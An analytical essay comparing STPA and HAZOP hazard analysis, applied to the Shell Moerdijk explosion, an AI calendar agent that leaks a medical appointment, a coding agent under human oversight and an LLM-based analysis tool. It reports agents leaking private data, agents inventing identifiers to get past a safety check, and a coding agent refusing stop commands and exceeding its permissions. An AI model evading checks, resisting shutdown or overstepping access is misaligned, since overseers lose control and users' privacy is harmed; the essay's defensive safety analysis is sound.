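STPA's advantage on the warming step is smaller than it appears in the table. The entry reads "provided, when the liquid can react with the catalyst", but an analyst in early 2014 would have needed a reason to suspect that reaction before adding the condition.

Shell's confidence came from a 1977 test in which it heated ethylbenzene to 130 °C with the catalyst then in use and found no reaction. It later adopted a catalyst from another manufacturer. In 2011 that manufacturer changed its production process, and the content of certain chromium compounds rose from 0.1–0.2% to as much as 5%. These compounds can supply oxygen to a reaction. The change was within the agreed specification, so the manufacturer did not point it out to Shell, although the safety data sheet listed the new figure. Shell reviewed the risks of the new version in 2014 but assumed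 it would behave like the old one and did not test it with ethylbenzene.

Suppose an STPA team had drawn up a context table for the warming step, with one variable for the phase of the start-up and another for whether the pellets were wet. Shell already knew that dry pellets could lead to a runaway reaction once hydrogen was present, so the team would have marked that context as hazardous. For the warming phase, with no hydrogen, it would probably have written "not hazardous", which would have been wrong even though the table was complete. A HAZOP team that considered dry pellets during warming would probably have misjudged the consequences in the same way.

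Better evidence comes from a study Shell actually carried out in 2010 and 2011. Its purpose was to find unwanted chemical reactions in the plant, a much more specific prompt than anything in either list. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the team never asked whether ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst, because the method was poorly suited to complex substances such as catalysts and the team concentrated on parts of the plant it thought more dangerous. *Boom what happened*, an account by the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, reports a similar explanation from Shell's safety engineer, Marion den Hollander, who said Shell had left the reaction out of its test programme because it considered ethylbenzene inert.

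A team that shared this belief, and so misunderstood the hazard, could still have found useful precautions by taking an earlier incident seriously. In 2010 a similar Shell unit in Nanhai, China, had a runaway reaction while operators were warming it, and the temperature exceeded 685 °C. Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak. An STPA analyst who accepted that explanation could still have written "operators warm the reactors when hydrogen is leaking in and some pellets are dry". A HAZOP team could have identified the same hazard with the guide word "as well as". Either team might then have recommended better wetting, more temperature sensors and a gas outlet that stayed open, all of which would probably have helped at Moerdijk too.

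### Searching for false beliefs

STPA analysts look for false process models when they write loss scenarios, and this search seems designed for this problem. At Moerdijk it would have worked well for some beliefs. The analysts knew that pellets could be dry, so they could have imagined an operator who thought they were wet. They could also have imagined one who thought the gas outlet was open.

The belief about ethylbenzene is much harder to find, because the analysts would have shared it. They would also have had little reason to look for it. If they had decided that warming with ethylbenzene was safe, they would have had no unsafe control action to explain with a loss scenario.

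The search is more promising higher up the control structure. Someone at Shell had to approve each new catalyst, and that approval is also a control action. Approval is unsafe when the composition has changed in a way that matters and nobody has tested the new catalyst. An analyst could identify this unsafe control action without suspecting ethylbenzene. In the loss scenario, the person approving the catalyst would believe it was unchanged because the manufacturer reports only changes outside the specification. A reasonable recommendation would be to compare the data sheets and repeat the 1977 test whenever the composition changes.

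In her 2026 article, Leveson similarly suggests recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and monitoring for changes that could make them false, such as a change in the catalyst. A HAZOP team could keep such a record too. However, Shell already had a procedure for reviewing changes, and its 2014 review of the catalyst still went wrong because the reviewers relied on what they thought they knew. It would have been safer to require a laboratory test than another opinion.

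Leveson writes that "everyone believed" ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, which was true of the people at Moerdijk but not of everyone at Shell. The operators at Nanhai had told the investigators that they thought ethylbenzene was causing the problem, but the investigators did not look into it. One of those operators could have supplied the missing context to a team using either list. Den Hollander drew the related lesson that development and design teams should let outsiders help review their work.

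### Judging with hindsight

Each row of the table matches a prompt to an event that looks important because of the explosion. A team working before the accident would have had dozens of other steps and commands to consider, with nothing to distinguish these five. Leveson warns that hindsight makes it easy to see what people should have done, and advises investigators to ask why people's decisions made sense at the time. The unsafe control actions she identified for Moerdijk have the same limitation, since she derived them from an accident whose causes she already knew.

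The same caution applies to the alarms, several of which sounded during the evening. Shell had trained the operators to stabilise, slow down or stop the process when it went outside its limits, and the Dutch Safety Board concludes that they should have intervened. But it also notes that the number of alarms was not unusual for a start-up, and that liquid levels had fluctuated in earlier start-ups.

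An analyst who objected to the ethylbenzene in early 2014 would have been in a similar position. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk* notes that operators had flushed the reactor with warm ethylbenzene many times before. The analyst would have had to argue against that experience, a laboratory test and the official explanation of what had happened at Nanhai.

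## An AI calendar assistant: both lists applied to a plan before it runs

At Moerdijk, a team could not have learned from either list that ethylbenzene would react with the new catalyst. Moving a meeting in a calendar takes no specialist knowledge, so it is a better case for comparing the prompts themselves. The plan is also short enough to go through in full with both lists.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that resolves clashes in its user's calendar. The agent runs after every edit and has tools for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues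 about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and all three tools worked properly.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) records a real agent making this mistake. A user asked the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.7, to pick out the shared Saturday plans from a calendar so that Sam, a member of the household, could plan the driving. The message to Sam mentioned another person's IVF appointment, which was next to the errands on the calendar. The agent also never carried out a calendar action that the task required, so the run contained both an omission and a disclosure.

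*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in working email, calendar and other applications filled with invented data. On a single run, each agent leaked protected information in between 32.5% and 94.4% of tasks. Calendars had the highest average leakage of any source. The agents leaked credit card details much less often (17.1%) than personal preferences (84.7%). Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. But they never asked for the protected information itself.

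### From losses to rules that a program can check

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems in advance. They list the people with a stake in the agent, including indirect ones such as the other attendees. They write down what each person values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Attendees value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about a change. The analysts then ask which behaviours of the system could lead to each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. For the calendar agent they arrive at two:

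- Notification emails include only the essential details of an event (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly tells all the other attendees.

A language model may interpret these requirements in more than one way, so Doshi and colleagues refine each into a specification that a program can check. The privacy specification limits where data can flow. Only an event's attendees may see its details, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see. The notification specification limits the order of calls, requiring that one email to every attendee directly follow each call that updates an event.

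A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four tiers of enforcement:

| Tier | What the program does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notice to each attendee after an update |
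| Confirmation | Asks the user | Whether an email may include private information |

The program needs labels that show which data is private. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that makes these labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to have labels that state what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output.

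They tested the idea with a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model contains the tools, the messages and their labels, and it defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, so the policies didn't block the whole task. But the test covered a model of the tools, not a running agent, and it relied on correct labels. If the calendar labels the medical appointment "public", the policies will let the leak through.

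Doshi and colleagues use a version of STPA in which the analysts simply ask which behaviours could lead to a loss. They do not publish a table of the four types of unsafe control action.

### One plan, two worksheets

To compare the lists, suppose the meeting has three other attendees, Bob, Ana and Tom. The agent proposes the following plan, an invented extension of the published example:

1. List tomorrow's events.
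2. Move the meeting from noon to 3 PM.
3. Email Bob the new time.
4. Email Ana the new time.
5. Email Tom the new time.

Unlike the agent in the original example, this one doesn't plan to ask the user first. The hazards are that someone receives private information without the user's permission, that the calendar is wrong or contains a clash, and that an attendee has the wrong time for the meeting.

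The next table shows what a team might write down using the eight procedural guide words. It combines the three emails because they differ only in their recipients.

| Guide word | List events | Move the meeting | Email an attendee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No finding | No step asks the user to approve 3 PM | No step checks that the move went through |
| Skip | Agent relies on an old listing | Meeting stays at noon | Attendee never hears of the change |
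| Part of | N/A | Agent changes the start time but not the end time | N/A |
| More | Agent lists the whole month, including more private events | Agent moves every meeting in a weekly series | Agent sends the same email twice |
| Less | Agent lists only the morning and misses a clash at 3 PM | Agent moves the meeting to 12:30, which still clashes | Email omits the new time |
| Out of sequence | N/A | Agent moves the meeting before reading the calendar | Agent sends the email before moving the meeting |
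| As well as | No finding | Agent also writes the reason in the meeting's description | Email also gives the reason for the move |
| Other than | Agent lists the wrong day | Agent moves a different event | Email goes to a different Bob |

An illustrative STPA table for the same plan has three commands and four types:

| Command | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
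| List events | Agent picks 3 PM without knowing whether it is free | No hazard found | Agent lists events too early, and someone books 3 PM before the move | N/A |
| Move the meeting | Meeting still clashes with the appointment | Agent moves the wrong event, moves the meeting without approval, or writes the reason in its description | Agent moves the meeting after people have already gathered for it | N/A |
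| Email an attendee | Attendee goes to the meeting at noon | Email reveals the appointment, or goes to someone who isn't an attendee | Agent sends the email before it knows that the move went through | N/A |

Both tables include a disclosure that the published specifications do not cover. The agent could write the reason for the move in the meeting's description, where attendees may be able to read it. The privacy requirement and its specification restrict only emails. A broader rule against sending private data to any tool that writes data externally would cover this disclosure if the update tool were labeled as such a tool.

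A strict analyst might treat listing events as feedback, since it changes nothing in the calendar, and leave it for the loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say such differences in classification usually don't matter much, because the same problems come up either way.

### Counting prompts and contexts

The plan's five steps and HAZOP's eight guide words give 40 combinations, or 24 once the team combines the emails into one step. In STPA, three commands and four types of unsafe control action give 12. The difference grows with the number of attendees if the team keeps the emails separate. With 50 attendees, the plan would have 52 steps and 416 guide-word combinations, but the STPA table would still have 12 cells.

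That makes STPA look much quicker than it is, because an analyst has to consider each command in different contexts. For the email command, three variables matter: whether the move succeeded, failed or has an unknown result; whether the recipient is an attendee; and whether the recipient has already heard about the change. These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts. The agent could send or withhold the email in each, so there are 24 candidates for one command. Whether the email contains private information is a fourth variable, but it applies only when the agent sends the email, so it adds 12 candidates, for a total of 36.

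Most of these candidates are harmless or obvious, but one context contains a conflict. Suppose the calendar does not respond to the update, so the agent can't tell whether the meeting has moved, and Ana has not heard anything yet. Ana will arrive at the wrong time if the agent emails her and the move failed, or if it stays silent and the move succeeded. The agent needs to list the events again before choosing. A guide-word team could reach the same answer through "missing", but the context table makes the reason for the extra step clearer.

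An automated analysis can produce far more candidates than anyone can review. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) used an automated STPA tool with GPT-5 to analyse an assistant for medical records. The tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They randomly sampled 4% of them, grouped and merged those, and then sampled again. This was reasonable for studying what kinds of rules are possible, but a hospital could not discard 96% of its possible safety requirements at random.

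### Which list prompts each finding

Six of the findings from the calendar plan show where the prompts differ:

| Finding | Guide word | Type of unsafe control action | More direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent omits an email | Skip | Not provided | Equal |
| Agent sends an email before it has confirmed the update | Missing, for the check | Wrong time or order | Four types |
| Agent moves the wrong event | Other than | Provided, for an event the user did not mean | Guide words |
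| Agent repeats an email | More | Provided, when the recipient already knows | Guide words |
| Email discloses a private detail | As well as, if the intent excludes it | Provided, when the email contains private information | Four types |
| Plan never asks for the user's confirmation | Missing | Provided, when the user has not approved the move | Guide words |

The guide word "out of sequence" does little to help an analyst spot the unconfirmed update, because the steps are already in the right order. The email comes after the call that moves the meeting, but that call may have failed. An STPA analyst has more reason to notice this problem because STPA compares the email with the actual state of the calendar.

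STPA may leave out the repeated email on purpose, because two identical emails are a nuisance but lead to none of the three hazards. A second copy is dangerous only if the meeting has since moved again, because it then gives an old time. "More" covers both cases, but "repeated", from Palmer and Chung's longer list, is more exact.

When the plan has no confirmation step, the HAZOP guide word "missing" directly identifies the step to add. The STPA entry takes a little more thought to apply, but it also covers an agent that asks the user to confirm 3 PM and then moves the meeting to 4 PM. A confirmation step would not prevent that error unless something compared the two times.

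### What an email must leave out

The disclosure is the most important finding in the published example, but "as well as" prompts a team to notice it only if they have defined the step carefully. Suppose the intent of step 3 is "tell Bob about the change". An email saying that the meeting has moved because of a medical appointment fulfils this intent. People often explain why they are moving a meeting, so a team could read that email and find no deviation.

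Suppose the intent is "tell Bob the new time, and nothing about the user's other events". The explanation is then an extra action, and the guide word "as well as" fits it exactly. Bridges and Al-Zahrani advise teams to define the complete intention of each step to find out whether one written step is several actions. For an agent that handles private data, the intention also needs to cover what the step must not do.

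The tasks that Guo and colleagues built are a good model for this. Each task lists the public attributes the agent may use, the protected attributes, and the people who must not receive the protected ones. The researchers also check that the agent can finish the task using only the public attributes. A HAZOP team could do the same with the calendar plan. Bob needs only the meeting's title, place and new time to attend.

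This is partly circular, because a team that writes "nothing about other events" has already thought of the disclosure. STPA has the same problem at an earlier step, since someone has to list the disclosure of private information as a hazard. But the analyst does that once and can then check every command against it, including the update that puts the reason in the meeting's description, whereas a HAZOP team has to remember the exclusion each time it writes an intent. Asking what each person values, as Doshi and colleagues do, is a good way to find the hazard, and a HAZOP team could also do this before writing its intents.

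### Tool calls that last

The duration column is empty because each tool call in the plan is discrete, like Start Brake and Stop Brake. The call to move the meeting ends once the calendar has made the change.

It would be a mistake to drop the column for all agents, though. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to review every type that they have marked as not applicable. Two kinds of tool call would give this column real entries:

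- **Open permissions.** The agent might share the user's calendar with Ana so that they can find a new time. If the access stays open after they have agreed on one, Ana can keep reading the user's private events. If it ends too soon, they can't finish.
- **Long-running jobs.** The agent might start a job that watches for replies and moves the meeting whenever someone objects. If it runs for too long, it could move the meeting again after everyone has agreed. If it stops too soon, it will miss Tom's reply.

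Analysts can also describe the shared calendar as two discrete calls, one to grant access and one to withdraw it. Withdrawing access too late is then a timing error. This works well if "withdraw access" is on the list of commands, but an agent's plan may contain only the call that grants access. Analysts are less likely to overlook when access ends if they treat it as one continuous action.

### Turning findings into rules

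Reviewers can turn one finding from each list into a rule for the calendar agent. We write a plan as a sequence of calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ.

The **approval rule** comes from the guide word "missing". If aᵢ moves event e to time t, an earlier call aⱼ must obtain the user's approval for moving e to t.

The type "provided" gives the **content rule**. If aᵢ emails recipient r about event e, then r must be an attendee of e, and the email may contain only the title, place, old time and new time of e.

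The content rule comes from reversing the unsafe control action in which an email reveals the appointment. A program would have trouble recognising private information in ordinary prose, so the rule lists what an email may contain instead of what it must leave out.

The plan breaks the approval rule at step 2, and a program can detect this before any call runs. The program also needs a reliable record of the user's approval. A button that shows the event and the new time would provide one, whereas a program that had to interpret "yes, sure" in a chat could get it wrong.

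The content rule is harder to check this early because the plan doesn't include the text of the emails. If the agent writes each email just before sending it, the program can check it only then. If the plan uses a fixed template with four blanks, the program can check the template in advance. The agent then can't add an apology or an explanation, but that seems much less important than not revealing a medical appointment.

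Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong, as the two published specifications show. The notification specification applies to every call that updates an event, including one that fails. Read literally, it would require the agent to tell three people about a change that never happened. It also requires the emails to directly follow the update, so the agent can't list the events again to check the result first. A better version would require one email to each attendee after a listing has confirmed the move.

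The privacy specification has a different problem. The agent chose 3 PM because the medical appointment took up noon, so the new time is partly derived from private information. Under its strictest reading, the privacy specification would stop the agent from telling Bob the new time, which the notification specification requires. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking every email after a listing, which would also stop steps 3 to 5. As a more flexible alternative, they suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the emails. The content rule avoids the conflict by explicitly permitting the new time.

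With these corrections, the plan has seven steps:

1. List tomorrow's events.
2. Ask the user to approve moving this meeting to 3 PM.
3. Move the event that the user approved.
4. List the events again, and stop if the meeting is not at 3 PM.
5. Email Bob from the template.
6. Email Ana from the template.
7. Email Tom from the template.

Many rules for agents are simpler than these. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline and retail assistant, an in-car voice assistant and the medical records assistant, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Only five of the 93 needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of data. Most of the rest needed a simple check on a tool call, such as whether the ticket to be cancelled belongs to the person asking. Language models wrote the entire medical policy, so the share could differ for rules written by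 a hospital.

### An order for using both lists

A reviewer who applied both lists in full to the original plan would go through 40 + 12 = 52 prompts and find many of the same problems twice. The following order avoids most of the repetition:

1. **Agree on the hazards.** Ask what the user and the other people affected value, and what they could lose.
2. **Write the intent of each step.** Include what the step must leave out, using the hazards as a guide. Combine steps that differ only in their recipient.
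3. **Apply the four types to each distinct command.** For the calendar plan, this takes 12 prompts. Consider amounts and settings under "provided".
4. **Apply only the guide words that add something.** These are "missing", "as well as", "other than" and "repeated". With three commands, they add another 12 prompts.
5. **Work through the contexts of commands that are hard to undo.** The user can move a meeting back, but nobody can make Bob forget an email.
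6. **Write every finding in the same form.** Give the command, the context and the hazard, whichever list it came from, and merge the duplicates.
7. **Turn the findings into rules and assign each to a tier.** The content rule belongs on the blocklist, and the approval rule calls for confirmation.

This leaves out "skip" and "out of sequence" because "not provided" and "wrong time or order" cover them well. "Part of", "more" and "less" mostly concern amounts, which the reviewer considers in the third step. The reviewer has 24 prompts in total before the work on contexts.

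Nobody has tested this order, and a reviewer who has just filled in the STPA table may hurry through the guide words, expecting to find nothing new. If two people are available, they could do steps 3 and 4 separately and compare their findings. A company could also save the full procedure for plans that could cause serious harm, much as Bridges and Al-Zahrani reserve the full set of guide words for the most hazardous procedures.

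### What the rules still miss

A plan can satisfy every rule and still be unsafe, because the rules themselves can be wrong. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, including the one by Doshi and colleagues. They consider writing correct rules the main bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. The results were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Those models are old and the tasks were not safety rules, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. But a program that checks a plan against a wrong rule can still approve an unsafe plan. The notification specification, which people wrote, has this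 kind of flaw.

Blocking bad actions may also lead an agent to look for another way to finish. Dantas and colleagues describe a test of customer-service agents in which a safety system stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many invented user identifiers to get past a check. Similarly, if a rule stops the calendar agent from emailing Bob about the appointment because he is not attending, the agent could add him as an attendee, and the email would then satisfy the privacy specification.

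That result comes from a single study of two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating for certainty. By contrast, Hong and colleagues found in their own tests that enforcing rules in code maintained or improved the task completion rate. They suggest that a clear error message lets an agent try a safe alternative. The message for a blocked email could therefore list the four allowed details, so that the agent has an acceptable way to continue.

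Invented or mistaken identifiers need their own rule. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems for checking agents and found that none fully tested whether an identifier was genuine. They recommend comparing each identifier with a list of valid ones. For the calendar, this would stop the agent from moving an event that doesn't exist, but not from moving the wrong real event, since its identifier is also valid. The guide word "other than" most directly prompts analysts to consider moving the wrong event. To catch this error, the program should compare the identifier with the one the user approved.

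The calendar plan is short enough to check as a whole. According to the survey, existing methods for checking whole plans against formal rules handle about 5 to 30 actions, while some software tasks take hundreds. But the plan may change as it runs, because most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. A program that checks one call at a time can stop a bad email, but when the agent moves the meeting, it cannot check whether the three emails will follow. A program that checks the whole plan can check for all three in advance, but the result holds only if the agent follows the plan. Some errors, such as misreading a tool's reply, arise only during execution.

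Doshi and colleagues imagine an agent that can negotiate over email. If Bob replies that 3 PM is impossible, the agent will have to find another free time, get a new approval and send three more emails. None of these steps were in the plan the reviewers approved. A program can apply the existing rules to them automatically. But if the agent proposes something new, such as sharing the user's calendar with Bob, someone has to go through both lists again for that command before it runs.

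## A coding agent and an AI analysis tool: commands that lie outside the plan

The rules for the calendar agent depend on decisions that its plan doesn't describe. The user has to approve the new time, and a program has to block any email that reveals too much. Approving and blocking are control actions too, and either can be unsafe. The user might approve a move without reading it, or the program might block an email that an attendee needs. A reviewer who checks the plan step by step could miss both errors, because the agent doesn't give these commands.

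Two studies from 2026 use STPA to examine such commands. One looks at the people who supervise a coding agent, and the other at the checks and approvals around an AI tool that writes hazard analyses.

### Seven commands around a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues analyse a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, which they pieced together from published safety frameworks, risk reports and similar documents. They are concerned that people could lose the ability to restrict, check, undo or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assume that the company already monitors its agents and has people review their code.

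The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. Together they have seven commands, five of which people give to the agent. Only the agent's own two commands, writing code and running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), would appear in its plan.

The table shortens four of the seven rows.

| Command | Not provided when | Provided when | Wrong time |
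|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer stops the agent | The agent no longer responds to chat messages | The agent is working normally | Too early: it isn't yet clear that the agent is unresponsive. Too late: the agent has already refused several commands |
| Oversight team stops the agent | The agent is producing harmful output | The agent is working normally | Too late: the harmful output already exists |
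| Engineer changes the agent's permissions | The agent has more access than its task needs | The permissions are already appropriate | Too late: the agent has finished the task |
| Agent runs shell commands | The task needs them | They go beyond the assigned task | No entry |

### Stopping the agent too early or too late

Stopping an agent that is working normally may leave a change half finished, with the old version of something deleted and the new one not yet written. A false alarm can also make people slower to give or obey a justified stop command later. Carlucci and colleagues include both possibilities in their loss scenarios, but none of their eight hazards describes a half-changed codebase. They therefore link the unnecessary stop to hazards that fit it poorly, such as safeguards that don't match the agent's abilities. Leveson and Thomas would advise adding a hazard for this case.

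The engineer may act too late, by waiting through several refused commands until the agent is clearly unresponsive, or too early, by interrupting useful work after the first unanswered message. The company therefore needs a threshold, such as a number of refusals. As with Autobrake's permitted delay, the analysis shows that someone must choose a figure but doesn't supply it.

The oversight team can act late even when everyone does their job. In one loss scenario, the team sees the need to stop the agent but must first go through a slow approval process. In another, the warning is waiting in a queue. According to the study's public sources, human review comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that made one change a minute would make about 30 more before anyone looked. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* predicts that wrong timing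 and wrong duration will be especially hard to deal with, because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds.

The engineer and the oversight team can both stop the agent, so each might leave that to the other. Leveson tells analysts to look for this confusion wherever two controllers command the same component. Her example is a friendly-fire accident in which one operator tracked aircraft inside a no-fly zone, another tracked those outside it, and it was unclear who was responsible for the boundary. Someone who reviewed each operator's instructions separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

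### Permissions and the empty column

The entry for changing appropriate permissions combines two errors. The engineer might give the agent access it shouldn't have, or take away access it needs. These errors need different safeguards, and the subcategories of "provided" in the *STPA Handbook* would have separated them.

STPA adds least to the analysis of the shell commands. A reviewer who has only the agent's plan could apply "skip" to a command that the task needs, and "as well as" to one that goes beyond the task.

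The study's full table also has a column for wrong duration, which is empty for all seven commands. This makes sense for the stop command, which is momentary, but less so for a command that lets the oversight team replace the agent's output with a more trusted model's. If the team switches this replacement on for a period, switching it off too soon would let harmful output through again. Permissions also last over time, although the table already covers excessive access under "not provided".

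### An analysis tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Tetteh and colleagues, is about a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA on other systems, such as a car's brakes. The study treats the tool itself as the system. Its controllers are the language model, a set of automatic checks called validators, a component that compares the answers of several models, a gate that controls which reports can leave the tool, and an engineer.

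The table places four of the resulting hazards under the types that seem to fit them best.

| What goes wrong | Type | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't log a call to the language model | Not provided | Record every call |
| The tool emails a report while validation errors remain | Provided, or wrong order | Hold the report until the checks pass |
| The tool reports total disagreement between models that merely used different names | Provided | Compare meanings instead of names |
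| The tool accepts a system description that someone has tampered with | Provided | Treat the description as data, never as instructions |

An unlogged call does no harm by itself, but nobody can later find out what the tool sent to the model or what the model returned. A step-by-step review of the brake analysis would probably miss this, because logging isn't part of analysing brakes.

The gate blocks emails and PDF reports unless the validators find no errors or the engineer overrides them. It always lets the engineer see a plain version so that they can correct the errors. The override is itself a control action, and it is unsafe when the remaining errors are serious. The tool requires and records a written reason, but it accepts any text, such as "we have a deadline".

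Tetteh and colleagues turned their findings into eight rules and tied each to a specific part of the program. The tool has 21 other rules for writing a good analysis, such as applying all four types to every command and not inventing safety standards.

### How well the tool did

The researchers ran the tool on a description of itself and searched the results for keywords to see whether models would arrive at the eight rules themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while the weaker GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. The stronger pair also covered all eight for a second tool, a code-review assistant whose description doesn't mention logging.

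This is weaker evidence than it looks because the models had the eight rules in their prompt, and seven of the rules are explicit instructions to report the matching unsafe control action. The same search found none of the eight in the main analyses of an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, so the models weren't just repeating the rules regardless of the system. Without any rules in the prompt, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, compared with 3.0 when it had them all. But the tool's description of itself already mentions features such as the log. Running the second tool without the rules would have been a better test.

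An earlier run had suggested that the models covered all eight only when they had the fullest set of rules. Tetteh and colleagues report that they could not reproduce this result when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

They also tested behaviour with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations, and scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The 21 writing rules raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85. Adding the eight rules from the tool's analysis of itself made no measurable difference. The researchers had expected this, because a single answer doesn't involve logging or exporting a report. The experiment therefore can't establish whether those eight rules make the tool safer. Sending faulty reports to the gate and counting how many got through would be more informative. Safety engineers have not independently scored the tool's analyses, and the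 researchers have not tried the approach with HAZOP.

### The case for setting HAZOP aside

Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP for the coding agent but rejected it on the grounds that it assumes "well-defined process nodes with clear design intent" rather than a situation in which something may be working against the controls. This describes a HAZOP of pipes and vessels fairly well, but it is a poor reason to reject a procedural HAZOP.

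HAZOP moved beyond process nodes some time ago. According to Primatech's *comparison of hazop application guide* (2017), the 2001 edition of the IEC guide replaced "node" with "part" to suit a range of industries and systems. In *Development of a Hazard and Operability-based method for identifying safety management vulnerabilities* (1998), Kennedy and Kirwan had already adapted HAZOP to look for weaknesses in how organisations manage safety.

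The stop command is also clearly intended to halt the agent before it does harm. The agent's task may be less clearly defined, but that is a problem for STPA too. The study's table refers to permissions that exceed the task, shell commands outside its scope and work that doesn't match its specification. An analyst can't judge any of these without knowing what the task was meant to include.

The point about adversaries is stronger. Leveson writes that STPA covers both intentional and unintentional causes. Guide words can too, since "skip" applies whether someone forgot a step or left it out on purpose. But a HAZOP team would have to drop its usual convention against considering two faults at once, because an adversary could deliberately cause both.

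However, Carlucci and colleagues also use a method with the same limitation, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. They acknowledge that FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls, but they still found it useful for other risks. HAZOP might have been useful in the same way.

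### Guide words for a stop procedure

Suppose the company has a written procedure for stopping an agent:

1. The monitoring system flags a session.
2. A reviewer reads the session.
3. The safety lead approves a stop.
4. The reviewer stops the agent.
5. An engineer repairs the code that the agent changed.

A HAZOP team could apply guide words to this invented procedure just as it would to a reactor start-up.

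| Guide word | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Skip | The reviewer never reads the flagged session |
| Late | The lead approves the stop after the harm is done |
| Out of sequence | The engineer repairs the code while the agent is still changing it |
| Other than | The reviewer stops a different agent |
| Missing | No step covers what to do when the lead is away |

The HAZOP team would find the late stop. It would also find a stop command that reaches the wrong agent, sooner than an STPA team might, because that error appears only in the loss scenarios of the STPA study. STPA has the better prompt for a false alarm, because a reviewer who follows every step after a mistaken warning has not deviated from the procedure.

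The guide words therefore work quite well once the team has the right procedure. But a team given only the agent's plan would never examine the stop procedure, whereas STPA's control structure includes the people who can stop the agent.

### What the control structure contributes

Another part of the coding-agent study provides good evidence that the diagram matters more than the four types. Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in control loops from a written account of how an organisation should work. They listed 21 control relationships and found four actions in the public documents that nobody was named to carry out. One was pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls. They also found that a senior safety officer can allow a temporary deployment before a full audit, but no named person has the matching power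 to narrow a deployment.

Companies may have assigned these powers internally without publishing the details. Even so, the researchers found the gaps by asking who commands what, without using the four types. The gaps would have been hard to find with a procedural HAZOP because there may be no procedure to study. For a similar check on managers, Leveson suggests recording each one's responsibilities, authority and accountability on the control loop. This would show if a manager is responsible for pausing a model but has no command for doing so.

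Tests of the analysis tool gave a similar result. Four models analysed the same description of the tool under the same settings, and their tables had between 48 and 248 entries. The program creates four entries for each command, one per type, so the models must have listed between 12 and 62 commands. The whole difference arose when the models drew the control structure, and applying the four types then multiplied it by four. In another test, a shorter description left out the component that compares models, and the analysis had no findings about how that comparison could go wrong.

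The four types are still useful, since they help an analyst consider a false alarm as well as a missed one. But the analyst could also apply guide words to every command in the diagram, and only something like the two-by-two test could measure how much would be lost without the four types.

### Different analysts, different diagrams

The diagram is important, but Carlucci and colleagues say that two teams probably wouldn't draw the same one, and that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards too. They consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and argue that STPA at least makes those judgements explicit so that others can check them.

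In their own study, the STECA model has 15 controllers, including a person who approves or rejects code changes. The STPA model has three, and approving code is not among its seven commands, even though one of its hazards is that the company adopts the agent's work without an effective independent check. The researchers simplified the structure on purpose and describe the results as exploratory, but an analyst working from those seven commands would not ask when an approval is unsafe.

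Approval may be unsafe when the reviewer hasn't really checked the code. The FRAM analysis suggests that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code could end up confirming what the agent meant to do instead of judging what it did. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a person could overturn an algorithm's wrong recommendation but doesn't. That study classes the error as "not provided" because the command is "overturn", but the same lapse would be "provided" if the command were "approve".

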